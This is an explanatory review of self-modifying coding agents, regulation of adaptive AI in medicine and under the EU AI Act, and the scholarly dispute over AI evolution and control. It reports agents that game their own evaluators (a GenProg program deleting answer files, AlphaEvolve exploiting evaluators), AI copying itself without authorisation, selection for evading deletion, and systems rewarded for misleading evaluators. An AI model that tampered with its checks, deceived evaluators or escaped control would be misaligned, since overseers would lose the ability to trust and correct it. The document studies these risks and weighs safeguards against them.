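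They used two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The best agents also improved on tasks and language models that had played no part in their evolution:

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on it | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on it | 14.2% | 30.7% |
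| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence of general improvement, because an agent that had never seen Polyglot did almost as well on it as one that had evolved on it. The last row shows that transfer in the other direction didn't work as well.

The scores recorded during the search overstated the best agent's performance. In the Polyglot run, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on at most 50 tasks, where the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%. Some drop is likely even if no agent exploits the test, because a search that selects the highest of many uncertain scores tends to select scores raised by luck. Retesting the winner on new tasks gives a more accurate estimate.

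The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at changing itself. This is plausible because changing itself is a programming task, but the assumption would not hold for an agent that evolves to write poetry. Even in programming, a benchmark may reward skills that don't help an agent change itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

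*Hyperagents* (2026) describes Meta's hyperagents, each a single program that contains one agent for doing tasks and another for making changes, and that can rewrite both. The procedure for proposing improvements can therefore improve too, whatever the task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several fields. The approach also makes the search harder to oversee, because a reviewer who understands how the program changes itself in one round may find a different procedure in the next.

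All these systems select changes only by their test scores, so a change that passes can still make an agent worse in ways the tests don't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent could pick up security flaws this way, and that repeated changes could amplify them or make the code too complicated to understand. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and recorded every change so that people could trace and undo it.

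A developer who stops the search and releases the final agent has a fixed program to test, like the frozen networks that aviation regulators plan to approve first. But Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a user's problem, so testing it before release can't cover the tools it will write later.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-modifying agents include a part they can't change, which would evaluate the rest and could halt it. The tests and their answers belong in that part too, because an agent that can edit its own evaluator could pass without solving the task. One of GenProg's programs deleted the answer files, but an agent with access to its evaluator could change the result without deleting them.

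## Rules for software that changes after approval, 2019 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that American regulators evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same. That works for a hip implant, which doesn't change after it is made, but software that learns may behave differently a month after approval. The evidence the regulator saw then describes a version that is no longer in use.

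*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* discusses a dilemma for regulators called "the update problem". If they approve systems that keep changing, patients may face risks that developed after the approval, but if they approve only fixed versions, patients miss improvements. Aviation regulators have put off the problem by starting with systems that don't learn in use, while medical regulators have tried to solve it.

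### The American change control plan

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes to a device, which the FDA would review together with the device itself. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. A significant change that would otherwise need a new application does not need one if it follows the authorised plan.

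The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain and divides it into three parts. The FDA replaced this guidance with a new version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can meet the law's requirements in other ways.

The first part describes the planned changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Typical changes are retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, or accepting images from another make of camera. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own. The device's intended use must stay the same.

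The second part is the protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data away from the developers. The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a change fails because of a fault in the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

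The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how one change could affect another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

### An alarm with a moving threshold

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the device gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 1, sounds the alarm at 0.60, and catches 90% of deteriorations. A simple plan could say:

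1. The manufacturer may move the threshold anywhere between 0.55 and 0.70, at most once every three months, and must make the same change on every device.
2. On data from new patients, false alarms must fall significantly. The manufacturer must also show, with 95% confidence, that the share of deteriorations caught is no more than 2 percentage points below the original device's.
3. The benefit is fewer needless interruptions for nurses, and the main risk is late treatment. If problems appear, the manufacturer will restore the previous threshold.

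The manufacturer proposes raising the threshold to 0.61. Its test data include 1,000 deteriorations, of which the original device catches 900. A higher threshold can only remove alarms, and at 0.61 the device misses 9 of those 900. This is a measured loss of 0.9 percentage points, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.7. That upper end is within the limit, so if false alarms also fell enough, the manufacturer can release the update and record what it did.

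Under this plan, a manufacturer with too little test data can't change the device. If the data included only 200 deteriorations, and the original caught 180 of them and the new threshold missed 2 of those, the measured loss would be 1 point, almost the same as before. But the interval would reach 3.6 points, so the update would fail.

A manufacturer that released the update anyway would depart from its plan. The FDA would then generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", so selling it across state lines would be illegal and the FDA could seize it.

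### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices they identified as authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered only 2024 and found a higher share, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified.

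Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has been changed under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The updated version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall accuracy as the original, on test data from patients whose data had not been used to train it. The developers also checked whether it was significantly worse than the previous version for any of the patient subgroups they compared.

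Fibresolve's developers retrained and tested it, then locked it again. It did not learn while doctors were using it. The FDA says it will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries for such updates. But Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. In practice, the plans have mostly made it easier to replace one locked version with another, and devices that keep adapting during use remain largely untried.

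### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than medicine. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the Act also covers systems that never change.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as safety-critical parts of medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

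This allows for systems that keep learning. According to one of the Act's introductory notes, in the text published by the consultancy DATUREX, automatic changes to an algorithm and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. For the hospital alarm, the provider would have to specify the range of thresholds and the tests before the first sale, much as in the United States.

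Article 15 adds a duty that applies only to high-risk systems that continue to learn. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose two wards each have ten patients who deteriorate, and the alarm catches eight in the first ward and four in the second. Staff record every case that sets off the alarm but only half of the others. The records then show nine deteriorations in the first ward and seven in the second. A system that retrains on these records will estimate a lower risk in the second ward and may sound fewer alarms there, so that staff record even fewer cases.

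The same records also overstate the alarm's performance. They show that it caught 12 of 16 deteriorations (75%), but it actually caught 12 of 20 (60%). A provider could therefore run every test in its plan correctly and still approve a bad update, unless it learns of the missed cases another way.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. These powers help a nurse less when an alarm fails to sound for a sick patient than when it sounds for a healthy one, and nobody at the bedside can see that the alarm's threshold has moved over the past year. Overseeing a changing system therefore also requires someone to compare results over time, which is partly why the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

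Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments entered into force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

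| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to systems of its kind generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This spares providers from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products.

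### Who decides that a change is small enough

In both the United States and Europe, the company itself judges whether each later update fits the description it wrote in advance. The main difference is who examines that description.

| | United States, medical devices with a plan | European Union, high-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the planned changes | The FDA | An independent assessor for many medical devices; the provider itself for most stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools |
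| Who judges whether a later update fits | The manufacturer | The provider |
| What happens if it doesn't fit | Usually a new application to the FDA | A new assessment, if the change is substantial |
| What records the company keeps | The change, its test results and the reasoning, for the device's expected life and at least two years | Technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months |

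The wording of the first description therefore matters a great deal. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of their first assessment. A broad scope takes more work at the start but saves work later. When the provider also carries out the assessment, the system may go on sale without anyone outside the company having questioned a vague description.

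CERRE uses the example of a system that ranks job applicants to show how hard it can be to judge whether a change is substantial. An employer might use a setting provided by the vendor to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data would stay the same, but the risks might change. Retraining on the past year's applications, which seems like routine maintenance, could make the system slightly less accurate for some demographic groups. The vendor might also replace the language model inside the product with a newer one. Whether any of these changes is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. An employer that makes a substantial modification can become the system's legal provider and take on the provider's duties.

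Medical devices in Europe must also satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, which the AI Act doesn't replace. Afdideh and colleagues find that no EU law yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's plans, and that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still unclear. A manufacturer with an FDA plan can reuse its tests and evidence in Europe, but it can't assume the plan will have the same legal effect there.

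### Improvements that nobody planned

One objection to these rules is that they allow only the learning that somebody foresaw, although much of the appeal of an adaptive system is that it may discover something its designers didn't expect. In one of the FDA's own examples, the manufacturer of the patient monitor retrains it to improve its sensitivity. The new version is no more sensitive, but it can predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't include prediction, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application before offering this feature. In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a planned change but has to use a different method for establishing the correct answers in its test data, which also requires a new application.

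The restriction is reasonable in the first case because predicting a crisis is a different task from detecting one, and the tests in the plan were not designed for it. Nurses might respond differently to a warning about a patient who still looks well, and a false warning could lead to unnecessary treatment. The rules allow the discovery but require new evidence before anyone relies on it. Without the restriction in the second case, which may seem harsher, a manufacturer could look at its data and then choose whichever reference method made the update look best.

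These replies justify the delay, but patients continue to use the older version while the FDA reviews the new application. The delay matters most when conditions change suddenly, for example when a new disease alters what normal readings look like, because that is when a device most needs an unplanned change.

### How small changes add up

Another objection is that the rules may allow too much change. Suppose the alarm's manufacturer raises the threshold by 0.01 every three months, and each increase makes the device miss another 9 of the 900 deteriorations it originally caught. If the protocol compared each version only with the one before, every update would pass. After two years, the threshold would be 0.68, still within the permitted range, but the device would catch 82.8% of deteriorations instead of 90%. If the protocol compared each version with the original, the second update would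 fail, because the total loss would be 1.8 points, with a confidence interval reaching 2.8 points.

Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update could pass if one measure improved and the other fell by no more than 5 points.

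In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update looked like an acceptable trade, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest version approved about nine updates. Average sensitivity fell from 79% to 72%, and specificity fell by about as much.

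Comparing proposals only with the original version can also fail. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared proposals only with the original approved about 42 updates and ended with a sensitivity of 75%. The policy that compared them only with the latest version ended at 80%, because it prevented the device from losing its gains.

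The FDA's advice to make both comparisons therefore protects against more than either would alone. But a device that has improved a lot could still decline in small steps until it is only as good as the original. Feng and colleagues' stricter policy guards against this by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far.

The policy also limits how often useless updates pass by luck. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing a test, and a manufacturer tries 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The policy gives the manufacturer a limited allowance for such errors. Each test uses part of it, which the manufacturer gets back only after a set time. In both simulations, this prevented the decline almost completely, but it also slowed progress when the updates were good. In a simulation where every proposed update was a real improvement, average sensitivity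 over the whole run was 75%, compared with 77% under the policy based only on the latest version.

The protection depends on conditions staying fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two models kept changing, the strict policy averaged a sensitivity of 69%, while a device that never changed averaged 71%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that earlier safeguards of this kind work only if the data keep the same statistical pattern, and looks for policies that can cope with shifts. This limitation is serious because changing conditions are one of the main reasons for updating a device. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the whole device every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

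Afdideh and colleagues built a system that carries out such comparisons and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They deliberately contaminated the training data for one update, and sensitivity fell to 70.2%. That was above the minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the first version. The system allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so it sent the update to doctors for review. The system also checks the version in use and can raise an alarm about it while approving its replacement.

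The system detects changing conditions by comparing new patients' data with older data. It reliably distinguished one hospital's patients from another's in batches of 500, and it raised no false alarms. A small hospital might need months to collect that many cases. The check also uses only the patients' measurements, so it would miss a change in what those measurements mean, for example if a new treatment made a once-dangerous reading harmless.

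Official reporting systems are poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy. The FDA's database collects individual adverse events, and Afdideh and colleagues note that such a loss doesn't count as one. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release. Some participants in the debate think its existing powers are enough.

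Small changes can also add up across several products, even if each product stays the same or improves. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, a second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The first system's supplier releases an update that its plan allows and that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The same estimate now means something different, and the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their makers tested them. The ward alarm could get worse although nobody has changed it. Comparing the first system with its earlier versions would not reveal this. Someone would have to test the three systems together after each update, and none of the suppliers controls all three.

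## The dispute over AI systems that evolve without human control, 2021 to 2026

The rules for updating medical devices and high-risk AI assume that a company decides when a new version replaces an old one. If AI systems produced and spread their own successors, nobody would make that decision. Researchers disagree about how close this is and whether evolution is already dangerous while people still control it.

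### Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, their differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants must inherit those differences. Because these conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, dog breeding meets them just as wild evolution does.

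Current AI systems meet all three conditions, at least loosely. Companies release many different models, and users vary them further with their own instructions and tools. Developers carry code, data and methods over from one version to the next. Successful systems are copied and extended while others disappear, though people still make nearly all of those decisions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine?* that developers often borrow from rivals or redesign large parts at once, so lines of descent mix. Changes also tend to be large and planned, unlike the small, blind changes typical of evolution in nature.

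Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small population that meets the conditions more exactly. Its 20 agents used the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions, or prompts. In every round, the agents tried the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, they lost 500 units for a mistake. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a fragment of text) they wrote. Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

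In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. An agent that wrote 90 tokens made a profit even if all its answers were wrong. These are the averages over ten runs of 25 rounds:

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
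| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The changes in the last row could be due to chance. Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though accuracy had no price, because the model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working. One surviving prompt began, "You are a silent calculator". The agents didn't plan this, since they never learned the payment rule and got no feedback.

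The experiment shows that selection can change a trait nobody meant to select for. It doesn't show agents escaping control, because the researchers' program did all the copying. The result depends on nobody checking the answers, since few customers would keep paying for a calculator that gets nine out of ten answers wrong.

### The case for concern

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will determine which AI systems people copy. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options. It will therefore sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Firms that insist on slow human checks will also fall behind. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be selfish, meaning that they further their own survival and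 spread with little regard for people. This might happen quickly, because a new generation of software could take minutes to produce. He proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as it did on a small scale among Tierra's parasites.

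AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive or evade them, whereas farmers have bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. An evolving system could do harm without being cleverer than people. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because it can pass on improvements it acquires in use. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, it might find and add ready-made code that helps it survive, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

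### Does imperfect control select for escape?

The institute's statement warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control. The usual comparison is with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

To test the claim, suppose that people try to delete unauthorised copies of an AI system. In each round, 1% of ordinary copies and 2% of copies with some evasive trait survive. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies then doubles every round. Whether their numbers grow or shrink depends on how many copies each survivor leaves for the next round. The table starts with a million ordinary copies and 1,000 evasive ones.

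| Round | Evasive share | Ordinary and evasive, if survivors leave 20 copies each | Ordinary and evasive, if survivors leave 60 copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 and 1,000 | 1,000,000 and 1,000 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 320 and 10 | 77,760 and 2,488 |
| 10 | 51% | fewer than 1 of each | 6,047 and 6,192 |
| 20 | 99.9% | practically none | 37 and 38,338 |

With 20 copies per survivor, both kinds die out, even though the evasive share rises throughout. With 60, the ordinary copies die out but the evasive ones increase by a fifth each round. The total falls from a million to about 11,000 by round 11 and then starts to rise, so until then anyone watching only the total would think the control was working.

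The biologists are therefore right about proportions, but this doesn't show that control must be perfect to succeed. Evasive copies increase in number only if each survivor leaves more than 50 copies. If the control were ten times as strict, letting through 0.2% of evasive copies and 0.1% of others, the evasive copies would have the same relative advantage, but each survivor would have to leave more than 500 copies for their number to increase.

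The calculation assumes that evasion never improves. If a later variant survived 6% of the time, it would grow with only 20 copies per survivor, so a control that barely works today has too little margin. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that unauthorised lines that would each die out can still accumulate if a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones. It also shows that selection can raise a population's average rate of unauthorised copying above a limit even if no agent's own rate changes.

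### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad conditions to show that selection applies to AI, then predicts the selfishness typical of blind selection in the wild. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet many dogs are docile because people killed dogs that attacked humans or kept them from breeding.

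Boudry and Friederich think the key question is who controls reproduction. They argue that AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw, so the systems' traits depend on what people want. Nor, in their view, does competition have to make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because regulators and passengers punish airlines for accidents. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is a harder case, because it can fail in more varied ways and its inner workings are harder to understand.

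They also say that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They argue that competition needn't lead to selfishness, but many other kinds of harm would still be possible.

Müller and his co-authors object that nobody is in central control when anyone can download and modify a model. They think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, because hobbyists, customers and criminals all select for different things. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that thousands of people with different aims bred dogs and crops in different directions without a central plan. He also treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-rewriting agents as domesticated, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents become parents. If a criminal breeds an agent that evades filters, he blames the criminal's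 intentions rather than blind evolution, which is a fair answer about the cause but would not make the agent easier to stop.

The domestication argument is weaker where breeders can't measure what they want. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing power. Suppose an evaluator's rating is a system's real ability plus whatever it gains by misleading the evaluator:

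| System | Real ability | Gain from misleading the evaluator | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The evaluator prefers B to A, although A is better, and prefers C to both. Harris proves that selection in such a model favours ability and deception together if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing an unchanged copy of itself. Without such assumptions, fitness need not rise at all. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adaptation to how people behave.

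Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove one way of misleading an evaluator, but automatic evaluators also have flaws, which AlphaEvolve exploited.

Boudry and Friederich argue that it is close to circular to suggest that a selfish system might hide its selfishness from its breeders, because the system would have to be selfish already. The Avida organisms that "played dead" are a counterexample to part of this argument, because they had no selfish intentions to hide. Boudry and Friederich also ask why developers would fail to notice and respond over many generations. Avida's developer did notice, but his first fix wasn't enough.

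### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism together with a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Boudry then answered on his own website.

The reply begins with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulation based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for the opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he accepts that the case for precaution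 is stronger when the harm would be catastrophic and permanent.

The principle can settle the matter only when it is applied to a specific measure. Banning the release of self-replicating agents would probably have few drawbacks, and Boudry supports it. Central control over every copy of every evolving system would have far greater drawbacks, especially for people who share and modify open models, so it needs stronger evidence.

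Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex evolving systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails once in 10,000 tasks, for example, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test tasks will miss the fault. Over a million tasks in use, it would fail about 100 times. Boudry answers that breeders judged animals and plants by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Such breeding can work, but it has also produced the kind of failure that worries his opponents. In an earlier paper, he and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A faulty AI system could also spread much faster than a potato variety, because millions of people can start using identical copies on the same day.

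Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about deception partly because they use the word differently. For Müller and colleagues, a system that deceives people gains leverage over them, however the deception arose, and could use it to acquire further abilities, including reproduction. Boudry reserves the word for cases where misleading others helps the deceiver, or its genes, to survive or spread. This includes a moth whose wings mimic something else, even though the moth doesn't know what it is doing. He argues that a language model doesn't meet this definition, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone, and that it only produces text resembling what a deceptive person would write.

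That may describe many present cases, but not every possible system. In Harris's model, a system gets more descendants by fooling the evaluator, so it meets Boudry's own definition without wanting anything. Boudry also notes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which should make the behaviour rarer. But companies can retrain only against deception they detect, so the success of retraining depends on how good their tests are.

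Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They acknowledge that this copying didn't result from evolution. Besides copying, natural selection requires inherited differences that affect how many copies survive.

Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, by accident or through malice. He thinks the result would be a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. But Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian, because their copies don't vary. Decades of experience with containing viruses is therefore limited evidence of how well people could contain AI systems that evolve.

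### Three ways to control reproduction

In the oldest of these proposals, *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider physical robots that reproduce by mixing or mutating their designs, which 3D printers and robot arms then build. They worry that such robots might multiply until they use up local resources, evolve harmful ways of doing their tasks (such as cutting up car tyres for the rubber), or come to dominate people.

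Their main safeguard is to allow reproduction only at a central facility. Staff there could limit how many robots it makes each day, inspect each design before building it, test each new robot before release, and shut down production with a "kill switch". Eiben and colleagues admit that robots might evolve ways around these measures, such as not sharing data about what they do, or perhaps finding another way to reproduce. People might also become fond of robots with big eyes and refuse to switch them off. The proposed remedies include a compulsory data recorder, like an aircraft's, and control over the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs.

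Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply the same idea to AI in general and want complete central human control over reproduction. This is much harder with software than with robots, which need motors and batteries. A program needs only a computer with enough capacity, and many of those are outside any central facility. Control over copying also would not have improved accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where every copy was authorised.

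Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a way to tell which systems can evolve. They would assess five properties:

1. The system can create copies or new instances of itself.
2. Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
3. Something produces variation, such as retraining or self-modification.
4. Some pressure, such as test scores, profit or evasion, affects which versions continue.
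5. The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Developers of powerful agents would keep lineage records of what each version inherited and would have to meet fixed conditions before release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and shutdown tests would check that the agent still stops in unfamiliar conditions. The main criteria in existing laws are what a system is for and how well people monitor it. Rana and Singh would add whether it can become a lineage.

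| Safeguard | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Central facility for robots | Too many robots, and designs that fail inspection or testing | Behaviour that appears only after release, and robots built elsewhere |
| Complete control over AI reproduction | Unauthorised copies on computers that someone monitors | Copies on other computers, and harmful traits that spread through authorised copying |
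| Lineage records and release thresholds | Systems able to evolve, and the relatives of a version that proves faulty | Unregistered copies, and harmful changes that no test measures |

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment suggests what lineage records could add. In the market that charged for tokens, an average of 93% of the final agents descended from a single one of the 20 founders, compared with 32% when removal was random. An overseer with those records would know that selection was strong and could find every agent related to a bad one. But the leading family also reached 47% in the market that fined mistakes, where the agents became much more accurate. The records can show that one family is taking over, but someone still has to check its answers to learn whether that is good or bad.
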